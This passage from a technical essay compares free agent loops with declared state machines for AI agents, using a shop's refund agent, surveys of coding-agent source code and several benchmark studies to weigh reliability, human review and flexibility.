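The model was Qwen3-235B with its step-by-step reasoning turned off. In one example, the user mentioned a finished step without asking the agent to repeat it. The agent with the checklist noted that the step was already marked as done, then did it again anyway. A refund agent could similarly pay twice, even though it could see the record of the first payment.

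The 98% score mostly reflects the program that refuses steps. Behind the same program, a simple script that attempts every requested step and remembers nothing would score 99%. When the model could reason before each turn, the two strongest arrangements no longer differed significantly. Enforcement therefore matters less with a stronger agent, although the shop may still want a guarantee that doesn't depend on the agent's reasoning.

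Enforcement helped only when code could detect from the state that a step was wrong. On a test of airline customer service, a program that enforced the airline's policy raised the large model's success rate from 39% to 54%. It made no difference to a smaller model that rarely broke the policy. On PM-Bench, where the agent has to recognise from ordinary text when to act, the program relied on a model's interpretation of that text. The smaller model did worse when the program enforced this interpretation than when it had only the transcript.

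This state machine lets the user ask for steps in any order and blocks only those that break a rule. The agent's own model extracts the steps and their dependencies from the user's plan, so a developer doesn't have to draw the machine.

### What builders choose

In *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), Rombaut examined the source code of 13 open-source coding agents. At least seven, including Codex CLI, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenHands, run on a plain "while" loop. (Rombaut gives the number as eight at one point, but names seven in the table and a later sentence.) Only one, Prometheus, is a compiled state machine. Eleven of the 13 combine several patterns, such as a free loop with a built-in cycle of testing and repair.

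One of the others, Agentless, finds the faulty code, writes a repair and validates it, always in that order. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites it as evidence that a fixed pipeline can fix bugs more effectively than an agent that plans as it goes. That evidence predates the current models. Agentless also writes at least 20 candidate repairs by default and picks one by majority vote, so some of its success may come from the number of attempts.

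Wei surveyed 70 open-source agent projects and classified 60% as agent loops, 10% as state machines and 5% as graphs. The rest respond to outside events or mix several designs. These labels involve some judgment, since Wei lists Codex as a state machine and OpenHands as event-driven, but Rombaut finds a while loop in both.

Wei also noticed that three of the four graph systems tended to get stuck in endless recovery attempts, while none of the seven state-machine systems did. This was an informal impression from reading code and bug reports, and it doesn't compare state machines with plain loops.

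Neither study measured which design works better. Plain loops may be common because they are easy to write. Coding also suits them unusually well, since tests reveal many mistakes and a developer can restore the files.

### Does a loop give up saved state?

OpenAI's Agents SDK and AGDebugger are counterexamples to Campos's claim that one big loop can't have checkpoints or pauses for people. Rombaut describes several more. OpenHands stores its history as events that it can replay. Cline records the state of the user's files after every tool call and can roll the files back. Moatless Tools can branch a run at any step because it keeps each branch's file changes separately in memory. None of these systems needs a developer to declare which step may follow which.

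Cline also supports part of Campos's argument. Its main function calls itself after each tool call, and every unfinished call to that function keeps some data in memory. Rombaut says this makes the program's position harder to save than in an ordinary loop. But Campos also says that a short agent with a single prompt and no tools may not need a framework.

OpenAI's 2025 guide to building agents warns that defining every branch in advance becomes cumbersome as a workflow grows more complex. Anthropic's 2024 guide distinguishes workflows from agents in the same way LangChain does. Fixed steps and free loops are both reasonable, but they suit different tasks.

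### A routine refund and an open question

The steps of an ordinary refund are known in advance, so a free loop offers little benefit. If the model chose the right next step 99.9% of the time and a refund took five steps, about one refund in 200 would leave the intended path. Some of these detours would be harmless, but others would skip the employee's review. In the declared machine, the model can still reach the wrong verdict, but it cannot bypass Review.

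Speed also matters when a customer is waiting in a chat. *Beyond IVR* (2026), a benchmark for customer-support agents, leaves out ReAct because it was too slow for live conversations. One of the paper's two designs follows the company's procedure as a state machine. At each transition, it replaces the model's instructions and changes which tools the model can use.

The declared machine has difficulty with unusual requests. Suppose a customer writes that the boots were a gift and asks for a larger size. The refund agent has no Exchange state, so the model has to treat the request as a refund or refuse it. The developer could add states for exchanges, store credit and lost parcels, but the diagram would soon be large. It is simpler to add one transition from Decide that sends any request the machine doesn't cover to an employee. This takes up the employee's time, but the machine stays small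 enough to check.

Now suppose the manager asks an agent why refunds for boots have doubled since September. The best next step depends on what the agent has just found. Customers' emails might mention loose soles, which would lead the agent to the supplier's records, and those might show a change of factory. If the agent can consult ten sources in any order, a diagram needs 90 arrows to connect each source to every other, and it rules out no moves between them. If the developer leaves some arrows out, the agent may need one of them to find the answer. A free loop is better here, provided its tools can only read data.

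*Advancing Model Research in AgentX* (2026) describes an agent that proposes improvements to recommendation systems. At first, engineers coded a set sequence of reading, checking and repair. New research papers and new systems to improve often required another coded branch, so the engineers let the model choose what to read and how to revise its proposal. Ordinary code still controlled permissions, budgets, output checks and delivery.

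The free loop also caused problems. The agent could keep reading without settling on a proposal, or reopen a broad investigation after a small comment from the reviewer. The team therefore separated exploration from revision. The agent now has to submit a complete proposal first, and afterwards works only on whatever is preventing its approval, so even this open-ended task ended up with some fixed structure. The team describes what it observed during development and doesn't measure how much either change helped.

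### Fixed stages with a free loop inside

The refund agent can use both designs. Its outer states stay fixed, and Decide becomes a small agent loop that can investigate a complicated case:

```
Decide:
    repeat at most 20 times:
        response ← ask the model for a tool call or a verdict
        if response is a verdict:
            save the verdict and its reasons
            leave the loop
        run the tool and save its result
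    if there is no verdict: go to Review
    otherwise: use the guards to choose Review, Pay or Notify
```

The tools in this loop can read the order, the shipping records and the return policy, but can't send money or email. The model may use the tools in any sequence. When it reaches a verdict, the code compares the amount in the order record with $100, as before. If the model hasn't reached a verdict after 20 rounds, the code sends the case to an employee.

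Prometheus, the state machine among Rombaut's 13 coding agents, works in a similar way. Inside each node, the model chooses its own tools. Conditions in the code, such as whether the agent has managed to reproduce the bug, determine the next node. Each node also has its own set of tools. The one that edits code has five tools for working with files, and the one that verifies the fix can only run commands. (A command can also change files, so this limit is weaker than it looks.)

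*MarkovSim* also uses the boundaries between states to keep the model's context short. The agent builds engineering simulations and records its work in files. Whenever it enters a state to generate, verify or refine a step, the program discards the conversation and builds a new prompt from the current step of the plan and a list of what the simulation already contains. The model can look up anything else in the files. The context held about 11,000 tokens at the start of each of these states and never exceeded 55,000, even in a run with 1,144 model calls.

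MarkovSim ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and attempted six engineering problems three times each. In 16 of the 18 runs, its answer was within 10% of the reference value. But the researchers didn't test the same agent without the states, so a plain loop that kept similar notes might have done as well. The agent also had help from a more capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, which played the engineer and made 27 corrections over the 18 runs.

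The two failures show what checks inside each stage can miss. In one, two steps used different units. Each looked correct on its own, and the mistake appeared only when the agent extracted the result. The agent then damaged the simulation while trying to fix the mistake. In the other, the answer had the wrong sign and passed every check, including the engineer's review. The refund agent could make a similar unit mistake if Find order saved the amount in cents and Pay read it as dollars. Pay would catch this by comparing the payment with the price in the order record, which it should do anyway.

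Information can get lost at each boundary between states, so having fewer boundaries helps. MetaAgent's first designs often had too many states. On the machine-learning problems, the average score was 0.61 without the step that merges states and 0.83 with it.

Two outer states may be enough for the manager's question about boots. The agent investigates freely in the first and sends the report in the second, after the manager has approved it. The refund agent needs more states, because an employee has to review large refunds before the shop pays them. But with a strong model, the shop could merge Read, Find order and Decide into one free loop and keep the $100 guard, Review, Pay and Notify as they are.
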